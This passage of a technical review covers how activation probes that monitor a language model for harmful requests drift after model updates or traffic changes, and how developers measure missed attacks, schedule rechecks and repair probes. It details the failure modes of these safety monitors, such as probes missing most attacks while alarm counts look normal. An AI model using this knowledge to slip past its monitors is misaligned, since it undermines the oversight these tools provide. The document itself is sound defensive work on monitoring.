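Schirmer and colleagues extend risk control to missed harm by choosing the threshold from the harmful calibration cases alone. The minimums in the table then apply to harmful cases, so certifying that a probe misses at most 5% of attacks takes at least 59 attacks, and with only 59, the probe must catch every one. Schirmer and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, where "harmful" meant a wrong answer. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms.

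### Where harmful cases come from

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers have to read about 50,000 random requests to find 50 harmful ones, and 500,000 to find 500. Marchant (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, concludes that most existing methods give poor estimates or cost too much when the rare class makes up at most one case in a million.

Requests that the probe flagged give a poor estimate of its detection rate, even though reviewers have often read them already. The probe caught every harmful request in that set, so its measured rate would be 100%. The set is slightly more useful after a model update, because the update may cause the probe to miss some of those requests, but it still contains none of the attacks that the probe missed before.

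User reports also miss some harmful content because the users who saw it were looking for it, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). Someone who asks a model for help with an attack is even less likely to complain when the model complies.

Reviewers therefore have to search the requests that the probe didn't flag, where attacks are even rarer. In the earlier example of a million requests, about 989,000 were unflagged and 200 of those were missed attacks, so a random audit of 10,000 unflagged requests would find about two.

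Pinterest's system improves on this by using a model's risk score to sample risky items more often. Every item still has some chance of being selected, and the score is never used as the label. The estimate weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias from uneven sampling. Across three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by number of views alone.

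Suppose a second classifier marks 50,000 of the unflagged requests as suspicious, including 150 of the 200 missed attacks. Reviewers read 5,000 of the suspicious requests and 5,000 of the rest. They find about 15 attacks in the suspicious group, each representing ten. They will probably find none in the rest, but any attack found there would represent about 188. This audit finds about seven times as many attacks as a simple random sample of the same size, but the standard error of the estimated total falls only from about 140 to about 105. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from attacks that neither classifier flags.

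Labelling errors matter more as harm gets rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the apparent violations are false. Missed attacks in the example are five times rarer. In a random audit of 10,000, the same labeller would flag about ten false attacks and two real ones, so a person should check every apparent attack before it enters the estimate.

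Pinterest labels most items with a language model and checks its labels against those of human experts. It uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per policy area to detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. Few developers will need that precision when measuring missed attacks, but these figures give an idea of how much labeling it takes to measure rare harm routinely.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, reduce the number of labels needed by dividing cases into groups, giving each group labels in proportion to its size, and favouring likely errors within each group. On handwritten digits with 100 labels, the squared error of their estimate was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On a small medical dataset with 50 labels, the squared error fell only 1.65-fold, and on another dataset favouring likely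 errors without grouping worked better. These gains depend on a score that is higher for likely errors, which a probe's own uncertainty may not provide.

Machine labels can also supplement a small number of human ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the human-labelled cases to measure the machine labeller's bias and subtract it from the estimate. They monitored a question-answering model with one human label and 15 machine labels at each step. The error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, or about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, compared with step 530 for human labels alone. The improvement is modest, and the method still needs some true labels.

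After a model update, the developer can avoid most of this work by rerunning a stored set of labelled harmful prompts. With 500 stored attacks, the developer gets the narrower interval above without labelling anything new. Because the set covers only the kinds of attack in it, the developer should add the missed attacks that audits find. It makes sense to report these additions separately, because they were chosen for having evaded the probe, and including them means the set's detection rate no longer estimates the probe's detection rate in traffic.

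### A separate count for each claim

A small group of cases can have a high error rate even when the overall rate is within its limit. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, analyze this problem for tool calls, where an attacker's text may harmlessly influence the body of an email but should never determine its recipient. If a group makes up a share p of all cases, an overall limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p within the group. Fields that set a recipient or account made up about 12% of their data, so an overall limit of 1% could allow an error rate of about 8% in those fields.

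Something similar happened on a tiny scale in Gao's AgentDojo test. One monitor had an overall false-alarm rate of 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from Slack tasks, where the rate was 14.3%.

A developer who wants to claim a 1% limit in each of ten languages therefore needs at least 299 benign cases in each, or 2,990 in total. Each claim has a 5% risk of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all ten hold, the developer can divide the 5% by ten, which raises the minimum to 528 per language. The same calculation applies to separate claims about each tool or scaffold, and harmful cases need their own counts. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues) lists scarce labels and finding the affected subgroups as open problems in medical AI.

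Some groups will be too small to support a tight limit. Even after combining data from six models, Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 fields containing credentials, such as passwords, which supports a limit of about 3%, not 1%. They pooled credentials with two other high-risk types of field and certified the pool at 1%, but they don't claim that limit for credentials alone. They warn that several fields from one agent run may be correlated, in which case the count overstates the evidence. Their remedy is to keep one randomly chosen field of each type per run, or to count the whole run as a single case.

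## How often should a tool be rechecked?

A recheck with hundreds of labelled cases takes reviewers' time, so few developers can run one every day for every tool. They can recheck when something changes, at regular intervals, or when a drift check raises an alarm. Each approach misses problems that the others catch, so most developers will need to combine all three.

### What each approach misses

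Rechecking a tool when something changes, such as the model version, can catch a problem before it reaches users. In a service with 100,000 benign requests a day, an update as damaging as Mistral-7B's move from base to chat model would make a probe raise about 14,000 more false alarms a day. With rechecks every 30 days, the developer would find the problem after 15 days on average, by which time the probe would have raised about 210,000 extra false alarms. Testing the new model before release would let the developer avoid them all.

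However, an event can trigger a recheck only if someone knows about it. Traffic can shift towards a new language over several months without any launch, and attackers don't announce new methods. The team that runs a probe may also not control the underlying model. Shire and Kim assume that the probe's operator knows neither when an update will arrive nor what data went into it. One safeguard that takes little compute is to run a few fixed prompts every day and compare the probe's scores with the previous day's, allowing for rounding differences.

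Rechecking a tool on a fixed schedule can catch a change whatever its cause, but on average only half an interval after the change happens. Each recheck also needs recent prompts, because old ones can't show that traffic has changed.

A drift alarm can go off within hours of a change, but it can miss a drop in the tool's detection performance, and many harmless changes also trigger it. An alarm is a good reason to recheck the tool early, but scheduled rechecks are still needed when no alarm goes off.

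### Which changes call for a recheck

In the table, "measured" means researchers have tested frozen tools under that kind of change and found losses. The amount of rechecking is a judgement in every row.

| Change | Recheck | Evidence that the change can do damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune, however short | Run stored benign and harmful prompts through both models; compare AUROC and both error rates at the current threshold | Measured (Duan; Shire and Kim) |
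| New release | As for a fine-tune, plus label tests for any dictionary latents in use | Measured (Shire and Kim; Galichin and colleagues) |
| Quantization | Spot-check probes; compare each important latent between the two models | Measured for AUROC and latents (Duan); judgement for thresholds |
| New chat template | Put the stored prompts into the new template, then test as for a new release | Measured for latents (Mei and Ma); judgement for probes |
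| New tool | Label new benign and harmful cases that contain the tool's output | Judgement |
| New scaffold | Measure false alarms and detection on whole tasks | Judgement, supported by arithmetic |
| New language | Label cases in that language, including harmless prompts worded like harmful ones | Measured (Balani and Panda; Aziz and colleagues) |
| Longer context | Test long benign and long harmful cases, with the harmful text in different places | Measured (Kramár and colleagues) |

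The rows for tools and scaffolds have the weakest support. The closest evidence is from AgentDojo, where Gao tested monitors on new user tasks but not on new software around the model. The chat-template row is uncertain because Shire and Kim did not separate the effect of a new template from that of new weights.

Researchers give slightly different advice about quantization. Duan recommends a full recheck after any fine-tuning but only a spot check after quantization, which rarely lowered a probe's AUROC by much. Shire and Kim recommend measuring a probe's error rates after every update, as does *The Base Case*, the anonymous study of OLMo and Apertus models. A developer can follow both recommendations with little effort by rerunning stored benign and harmful prompts on the quantized model and counting how many of each the probe flags.

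There is some reason to do this even if the ranking probably won't change. Duan did not report false-positive rates at a frozen threshold. Shire and Kim also cite a study of pruning, another way of compressing a model, which sets two of every four weights to zero. After pruning, a probe flagged fewer prompts at its fixed threshold, so it may also have missed more attacks.

For the first four rows, a developer can reuse stored cases and their labels, so software can run most of the recheck before each release. The last four rows need new labelled cases, which take time to collect. A developer could offer a new tool or language to a small group of users, label a sample of their requests, and test the probe on that sample before a wider launch.

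If several changes will go live together, the developer should test the exact combination. A fine-tuned model that passed at 16 bits is a different model at 4 bits, and separate results for fine-tuning and quantization don't show what happens when a developer does both.

### An interval for changes that nobody notices

For the remaining changes, a developer has to choose how many days to leave between rechecks. Checking often costs money, and checking rarely lets damage continue for longer. A simple model balances the two:

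- k is the cost of one recheck.
- T is the number of days between rechecks.
- λ is the average number of times a day that harmful drift begins.
- c is the cost of each day that harmful drift goes undetected.

One recheck every T days costs k/T a day. Harmful drift is equally likely to begin at any time between two rechecks, so it lasts T/2 days on average before the next one and costs cT/2. Since it begins λ times a day, the average daily cost of undetected drift is λcT/2. The total is

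cost per day ≈ k/T + λcT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −k/T² + λc/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2k/(λc))

Suppose a recheck costs $2,000 (k), harmful drift begins once every 60 days on average (λ = 1/60), and each undetected day costs $4,000 (c). Then T is √60, or about 7.7 days. The total cost is about $520 a day, half for rechecks and half for undetected drift. Rechecking every day would raise the total to about $2,030 a day, and rechecking every 30 days would raise it to about $1,070.

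The interval doesn't need to be exact. An interval twice or half the ideal length raises the total loss by only 25%. The ideal interval depends on the square root of λ, so an estimate of λ that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two.

The formula assumes that harmful drift begins at random, at a constant average rate, and rarely twice in one interval. It also assumes that each day of undetected drift does the same amount of harm, that a recheck always finds the problem, and that the developer then fixes it at once.

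The least realistic assumption is that a recheck always finds the problem. If each recheck finds it with probability q, and the drift continues until one does, the average delay rises from T/2 to T(1/q − 1/2). In the example, the best interval falls to 6.3 days if q is 80% and to 3.9 days if q is 40%. A test on only 50 harmful prompts has a q close to 40% if the tool's detection rate has fallen by ten percentage points. If the test cases include nothing like the new attack, q is zero and no interval will help.

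If reviewers need three days to label each sample, every drift lasts three days longer, which adds $200 a day in the example. This delay doesn't change the best interval, because checking more often doesn't make the reviewers faster.

### Estimating the numbers

No published study appears to estimate λ for activation tools. Duan and Shire and Kim measured how often particular model updates damage a probe, not how often damaging drift begins in live traffic. A developer who already rechecks after every model update can leave updates out of λ anyway.

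The developer's own record probably gives the best available estimate of λ. If rechecks found three harmful drifts in 360 days, λ is about 1/120 per day. If they found none in 180 days, λ could still be as high as 1/60, because at that rate the chance of 180 days without a drift is e⁻³, or about 5%. So half a year without a harmful drift is consistent with the example, in which the best interval is about a week. This calculation assumes that the rechecks would have found any harmful drift.

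The cost of undetected drift may be even harder to estimate. An operator can estimate the cost of false alarms from the time reviewers spend on them, but a missed attack might do no harm or a great deal. If c is 100 times higher, the interval is ten times shorter, or about 18 hours in the example. For extreme harms, the interval becomes too short for anyone to label the cases, so the developer needs another safeguard that doesn't fail when the probe does.

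Separate schedules for false alarms and missed attacks also make sense. An audit for missed attacks might cost 16 times as much as a test for false alarms, which would make the best interval four times as long, or 31 days in the example. If a day of missed attacks is also 16 times as harmful as a day of false alarms, the interval returns to 7.7 days.

Drift alarms can lengthen the interval, because scheduled rechecks then have to catch only the drift that the alarms miss. If alarms immediately caught three-quarters of harmful drifts, the effective λ would fall to 1/240 and T would double to 15.5 days. The daily cost would fall from about $520 to $260, plus the cost of investigating false alarms. One full recheck a month caused by a false alarm would add about $67 a day. The saving applies only to drift that the alarms can detect, so the developer should keep the original interval for missed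 attacks that look like ordinary traffic.

### Which tools to check first

A developer with many probes may be unable to run labelled tests on all of them before a release. Duan trained a predictor to estimate how much AUROC each probe will lose, before anyone tests it on the updated model. The predictor uses four groups of features:

- **Basic facts.** These include the model, the probe's target, its layer and the kind of update.
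- **Quality on the old model.** This covers the probe's AUROC, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and the share of positive cases it catches at fixed false-positive rates.
- **Signs of fragility.** Examples are how far the AUROC is above the minimum for a usable probe, and whether the update's purpose is related to the probe's target.
- **Geometry.** This includes the size of the probe's weights, the distance between the average activations of the two classes, and how that distance compares with the spread within each class.

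Duan compared the predictor with lookup tables, which give the average loss in similar past cases, such as those with the same kind of update and the same target. To test each method on new cases, Duan held out part of the data, trained on the rest, and predicted the held-out part. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

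| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitoring target | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

Duan had set 0.05 as the minimum margin for a worthwhile improvement. The predictor met it in three of the four tests, though only just for a new target, and missed it for a new model. The miss matters because most developers would apply the predictor to a model it had never seen, and Duan had only two models to learn from. The comparison may also favour the predictor slightly, since Duan reports the best of 16 combinations of learning method and features against the best of eight lookup tables.

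Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification", and ranking probes by predicted risk helps developers find more of the damaged ones early. When Duan rechecked only the first 30% of the ranked probes, this found up to 38 percentage points more of the large AUROC drops than using a lookup table or a random order. If 30 of 100 probes have degraded and the developer can recheck only 30, a random choice would find about nine of the degraded probes. A ranking that did 38 points better would find about 20, and the other ten would remain in service.

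Much of this benefit doesn't require a trained predictor. In a separate comparison, the correlation was 0.669 with the basic facts alone and only 0.703 with all the other features added. A developer without enough past results to train a predictor could start with simple rules from Duan's data, such as checking fine-tuned models before quantized ones and probes for personal data before probes for refusal.

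Any such ranking has a serious gap, because it predicts only losses of AUROC. Even a perfect forecast of those losses would have ranked the probes in Shire and Kim's main tests near the bottom, including those whose false alarms multiplied. A developer should therefore count every probe's flags on stored benign prompts, which takes little compute, and use the ranking only to decide which probes get the more expensive labelled tests first.

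### What regulators expect

Regulators have already had to decide when a changing model needs new tests. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) covers medical devices. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the approach of US bank supervisors. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models in the EU. None of them sets an interval for rechecking a probe or dictionary.

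| | US medical devices | US banks | EU general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | None; the manufacturer states how often it expects to update | None | At least every six months for a provider's most capable models, with exemptions |
| Triggers | Chosen by the manufacturer, such as observed drift or a set amount of new data | Depend on the model's purpose and method, and on how often and how much it changes | Further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, changed use, serious incidents |
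| Before a change goes live | The change must pass criteria set in advance | Validation generally comes before first use | The provider must finish a new risk assessment and report |
| Legal force | Non-binding guidance | Non-binding guidance | Voluntary code, one way to meet legal duties |

#### Medical devices

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device usually needs new authorization from the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get a list of changes authorized in advance, along with the method for testing each one. The expected frequency of updates can range from once a year or less to continuous. If a change fails the preset criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and doesn't make the change.

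The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. This would be useful for probes too. Suppose a developer accepts any update that lowers detection by less than three percentage points. Five updates that each lower it by two points would all pass, but together they would lower detection from 80% to 70%. Comparing each version with the original would show the full ten-point loss.

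These plans apply to AI in medical devices, so they would cover an activation probe only if it were part of such a device. They are also not evidence that regular rechecking is common in medicine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for monitoring after deployment.

#### Banks

The 2026 bank guidance replaced a 2011 document that called for reviewing each model at least once a year. The new version leaves the timing to each bank. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to tell users about the model's limitations and add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI developer could do the same with a probe that is waiting for a recheck.

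The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers simpler AI models but not generative or agentic AI. It does not address a simple classifier, such as a probe, that reads a generative model. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models.

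#### General-purpose AI

The EU code is the closest fit for a company that runs probes on its own language model. Providers that sign it must update their safety report on a model when they have reason to believe that their justification for accepting its risks has been "materially undermined". If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. They must give the report to the EU's AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, though in some cases the office can allow up to 15 more if it receives an interim report.

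The code also provides for smaller checks between full assessments, much like spot checks between full rechecks of a tool. The Future of Life Institute's copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes "lighter-touch" evaluations at points each provider chooses, based on factors such as elapsed time, computing power or user access. Providers don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

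A damaged probe would require a new report only if it materially weakened the provider's argument that the model's risks are acceptable. The six-month rule exempts a provider if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk. A model that stays the same while its users switch to new languages could qualify for the first exemption. An update would then again depend on someone noticing the change in use, and on the provider recognizing it as a reason for an update.

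The code applies to few companies. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and those providers can comply with the law in other ways. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can also withdraw at any time.

Six months would be a very long interval for a probe on live traffic. With the costs in the earlier example, that interval would be best only if harmful drift began about once every 91 years. The rule sets a deadline for a report on the whole model, so a provider that meets the deadline may still need to recheck individual probes every week.

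## When is repair enough, and when must a tool be rebuilt?

After a recheck finds a damaged probe, the developer has to choose a repair, and one that corrects a misplaced threshold may do nothing for a weakened ranking. The table lists the main repairs for probes from cheapest to dearest. (Dictionaries need further training and relabelling instead.)

| Repair | What changes | Data needed | What it can restore |
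|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reset | T | Stored benign prompts | False-positive rate |
| Restandardisation | The mean and spread used to rescale each coordinate | Stored prompts with the training set's mix of harmful and benign | Scores that have shifted or stretched |
| Realignment | A map placed before the probe | The same unlabelled prompts, run through both models | Ranking |
| Small labelled refit | The scale of the score, or a small new classifier | A few labelled cases | Error rates, sometimes ranking |
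| Full retraining | w, b, T and perhaps the layer | A full labelled training set | Whatever a probe can still read in the new model |

### Resetting the threshold

The developer runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the unchanged probe, and sets a new threshold using the old rule. Shire and Kim tested this on the nine cells from their first phase. The false-positive rate returned to 0.98–1.02 times its target with the original prompts and 0.96–1.02 times with fresh benign prompts from the same population.

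Those figures are averages over 200 divisions of the data, and a developer resets the threshold only once. A single reset on 1,000 prompts can easily leave the true rate at 0.5% or 1.7%. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for planning a larger sample. To get a false-positive rate p to within a fraction r of its target, with about 95% confidence, the developer needs roughly

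n ≈ 4/(r²p)

benign cases. For a 1% rate, accurate to within a quarter either way, that is 6,400 prompts. For a 0.1% rate it is 64,000.

Berlin, who works on security detectors at Cisco, also extends the reset to every threshold at once. At each release, the developer uses benign scores to fit a map from the detector's raw score to a published score with a fixed meaning. A published score of 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 to a 0.1% rate, so teams that block at one level and review at another can keep their settings. In a test on credit-card fraud, the actual rates at those two levels were 1.02% and 0.1005%. This is good evidence that the map is accurate, but the test covered only one version of one detector, so it doesn't show whether the map stays accurate over a series of releases. Berlin also hasn't tested it on activation probes.

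Resetting a probe's threshold restores its false-alarm rate but doesn't recover lost detection. In Shire and Kim's test of Mistral-7B's move from base to chat model, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it at the old threshold, which had become looser, and 35.1% after the reset, though these averages come from different divisions of the data. On their second dataset, detection for the same update fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after the reset. In the other seven cases, detection ended up close to its old level or higher.

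Resetting a probe's threshold can recover even less accuracy after harmful fine-tuning. When Lee and colleagues reset thresholds on benign prompts after such training, accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. A probe that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.67, because two-thirds of the test prompts were harmful.

The benign prompts also need to come from the population on which the threshold was validated. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case*, the anonymous study of OLMo and Apertus models, found that a reset worked only with inputs from that population. Developers also need to protect stored reference prompts from tampering, because a repair based on altered prompts can't be trusted.

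### Re-estimating means and spreads

Many probes rescale each coordinate of an activation before applying their weights:

z = (a − m)/s

Here m and s are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation on the training prompts. To restandardise a probe, the developer recomputes m and s from the updated model's activations and keeps w, b and T. If the update only shifted and stretched each coordinate separately, restandardising undoes the change exactly.

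Shire and Kim restandardised their probes on the original training prompts, half of them harmful, and the false-positive rate returned to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. Re-estimating the means alone seems to account for most of the improvement, about three-quarters across seven updates, though the share was too uncertain to calculate for five of the seven individually. They also describe the pruning study mentioned earlier, in which correcting the means reversed most of the fall in detection at a fixed threshold. Correcting the means can therefore sometimes restore detection without new labels.

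The prompts used to re-estimate m and s must have the same mix of benign and harmful prompts as the training set. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of −1 for benign prompts and 1 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. In a training set that is half harmful, the overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is 1.41. A threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts lies at 1.33, or 0.94 after rescaling. If the developer re-estimates m and s from benign prompts alone, they become −1 and 1. The rescaled benign values are then centred on 0 instead of −0.71, and 17% of them exceed 0.94. The repair has raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 17% even though the model has not changed.

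The same thing happened with real probes. When Shire and Kim restandardised on traffic that was 1% harmful, the false-positive rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times its target on their main dataset and 22 to 24 times on the other dataset. In eight of nine cells, this was worse than not restandardising.

### Corrections from live traffic

Live traffic is a convenient source of data for repairs because nobody has to store or label it. One method, quantile transfer, keeps the share of flagged traffic constant. If the probe flagged 1.4% of a traffic sample on the old model, the developer sets the new threshold so that the probe also flags 1.4% on the updated model. In Shire and Kim's tests, this kept the false-positive rate at 0.98 to 1.09 times its target, as long as 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update.

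The method fails when the harmful share of traffic changes. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful, and the probe catches 40% of it while flagging 1% of benign requests. It then flags 1.39% of all traffic. If the harmful share rises to 5% around the time of the update, the developer will still set the threshold to flag only the top 1.39% of scores. Even if all of those requests are harmful, the probe will catch only 1.39/5, or about 28%, of the harmful traffic.

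Shire and Kim measured something close to this. With 5% harmful traffic after the update, detection on their main dataset fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%. With 25% harmful traffic, it fell to 5% or lower. A wave of attacks would therefore cause the probe to miss most of the attacks, and the operator would see no change in the number of alarms.

*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim describe, shows that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be right for every update. Unlabelled scores don't show whether high values come from benign prompts that have shifted or from more harmful ones. Stored benign prompts avoid this problem because they are already labelled.

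### Realignment

If an update has changed the signal's direction so that it no longer lines up with the probe's weights, moving the threshold won't restore the probe's ranking of inputs. Realigning the activations can, and it needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that maps the new model's activations as close as possible to the old model's. The developer then applies A to every new activation before the old probe scores it.

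The new score is w·(Aφ(x)) + b, which equals (Aᵀw)·φ(x) + b. Realignment therefore uses unlabelled prompts to find new weights, Aᵀw, and adds no computation when the probe runs. The developer needs the old model, or activations saved from it, so it is worth saving some activations before retiring a model.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. The probe had degraded enough to need repair in 111 of them, and realignment repaired all 111. The personal-data probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. As controls, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations. Both made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

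Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe whose AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.69 and recovered to 0.71 would pass. The recoveries Duan reports for personal data and harmfulness were much better than required, but they are all measured by AUROC, which reflects only how well a probe ranks examples.

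Shire and Kim looked at the threshold instead, with much less encouraging results. They realigned probes in their 18 main test cells and after nine of their own fine-tunes, for 27 cases in total. The AUROC stayed high in every case, but it had been high without any repair. With a map fitted by ridge regression, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13.

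These results are compatible because the probes in the two studies had different faults. Duan's probes had lost some of their ability to rank inputs, and realignment restored it. Shire and Kim's probes still ranked well but had a misplaced threshold, which realignment isn't designed to fix. A map can also be accurate enough for ranking but too inaccurate for a strict threshold. For example, if it shrinks the spread of normally distributed scores by 10% around the benign mean, AUROC stays the same, but a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate now gives 0.49%.

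The amount of data may matter too. Shire and Kim fitted their maps on stored benign prompts, using 1,000 in the first phase. A Mistral-7B activation has 4,096 coordinates, so an unrestricted map has almost 17 million entries, while 1,000 activations contain only about 4 million numbers.

Realignment doesn't always restore the ranking either. Shire and Kim describe *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous October 2026 submission that follows probes through the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a retrained one, but the recovery was sometimes incomplete, and sometimes the realigned probe did worse than the frozen one. Dingeto points out that realignment also can't recover information the model no longer stores.

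### Refitting and retraining

A small labelled refit suits a developer who has only a few labelled cases. The simplest refit replaces the score s with cs + d and learns only c and d. If c is positive, the ranking of cases can't change, so the refit has much the same effect as a threshold reset, except that harmful cases also influence the result. Learning thousands of new weights from 50 cases is riskier, because many sets of weights will separate those cases perfectly and fail on new ones.

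Duan planned to try score calibration and small classifiers wherever realignment failed. Realignment never failed, so the study provides no evidence of how well these intermediate repairs work. The best evidence for them comes from tests on new languages, where Aziz and colleagues often corrected a threshold with one or two labelled examples of each class.

Full retraining is fairly easy if only the model has changed, because the stored prompts keep their labels and fitting a linear probe takes little compute. Shire and Kim used 4,000 prompts per probe. Validating the retrained probe takes more work, because it is a new tool with its own threshold and weaknesses.

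Retraining also gains little when the ranking was never damaged. In Shire and Kim's tests, it changed AUROC by a median of only 0.002.

If the traffic has changed and the model hasn't, realignment won't help, because the same prompt still produces the same activation. Resetting the threshold on newly labelled benign cases may be enough if the probe still ranks the new traffic well. Otherwise the probe needs training examples of the new kind, such as the long prompts that repaired Google's attention probe or the matched pairs that trained Schwarz's probes to distinguish security work from attacks.

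Retraining a probe in the same place is sometimes not enough. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, new probes read authorship less well after post-training in four of six model families on at least one collection of texts. At the positions of the text itself, even probes trained before post-training kept working. Their average loss was at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.88. A developer whose retrained probe performs poorly should therefore try other token positions and layers before concluding that the signal is gone. Harmfulness probes may behave differently, because authorship is not a safety property.

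### Anchored probes

Another approach is to build a probe that needs less repair in the first place. Bakker and Louizos describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They usually take 300 or 600 anchors from the training data. The angle between an activation u and an anchor's activation v is

angle = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. In the main version, u and v are each the activations from all layers joined into one long vector, so the developer doesn't have to choose a layer. To move the probe to a new model, the developer runs the anchors through that model once, without labels, and applies the probe's existing weights to the new angles. If the new model's activations were a rotated copy of the old ones, every angle would stay the same.

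On average, probes moved to a different model kept 85.0% of their AUROC above chance for safety monitoring, 88.1% for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct, and more for trivia. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 is 0.45 above chance, so keeping 85% would leave it at 0.88. For these figures, Bakker and Louizos chose among probes from several source models, using labelled data from those models but not from the new one. Ordinary probes moved between two models of the same size performed at chance on trivia.

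The same study tested probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes after smaller changes to the model, namely quantization and fine-tuning on refusals. The table gives the change in AUROC after each.

| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Anchored, six layers together | Anchored, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, quantized | −0.036 to −0.023 | −0.003 | −0.026 to −0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | −0.098 to −0.080 | −0.042 to −0.033 | −0.074 to −0.040 |
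| Qwen2.5-7B, quantized | −0.003 to −0.002 | −0.001 to +0.001 | −0.004 to −0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | −0.081 to −0.048 | −0.012 to −0.001 | −0.130 to −0.065 |

The six-layer version lost far less than ordinary probes, but much of that benefit may come from combining layers rather than from using angles. Anchored probes that read a single layer lost more than ordinary ones on the fine-tuned 7B model. A rotation would also have changed the angles in these tests, because Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the original model. When they ran the anchors through the updated model instead, the six-layer probes did no better overall, and on the 3B model they sometimes did clearly worse. Testing an ordinary probe that reads all six layers would settle the question, but the comparison doesn't include one.

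Anchored probes also failed on some new models. Every probe for correct answers on TruthfulQA, a trivia benchmark, performed near chance when moved to Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model worked well. On GPT-OSS-20B, moved probes for correct mathematics had an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.79 for one trained on that model. An operator could not have predicted these failures from the probes' results on their original models.

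Losses were also larger at strict false-positive limits. In one safety test, AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, while the share of positive cases caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. Neither measure shows how an old threshold would perform on the new model, so an anchored probe still needs a threshold check after every change.

### Choosing a repair

1. Find out what changed. After a model update, run the stored labelled prompts through both models. After a change in traffic, label new benign and harmful cases first.
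2. Measure AUROC and both error rates at the current threshold. If all three are acceptable, leave the probe alone.
3. If the ranking is intact but the error rates are off, reset the threshold on benign prompts from the current population. Then measure detection again, at the new threshold.
4. If a model update has weakened the ranking, try realignment, then reset the threshold on benign prompts that played no part in fitting the map.
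5. If detection is still too low, or if new traffic has weakened the ranking, retrain with suitable labelled cases. Try other layers and token positions if the first attempt fails.
6. If no new probe can read the property well enough, stop relying on probes for it and use another safeguard, such as a classifier that reads the text.
7. After any repair, test the complete tool on benign and harmful cases that the repair did not use.

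A repaired tool needs to be tested on new data because a repair always looks good on the data used to make it. A threshold chosen to flag ten of 1,000 prompts will flag ten of those prompts, but it may flag more or fewer in a new set of 1,000. Trying several repairs adds another bias, since the one that scores best on a test set probably did so partly by luck. A developer who compares repairs therefore needs one set of cases for choosing among them and another for the final test.

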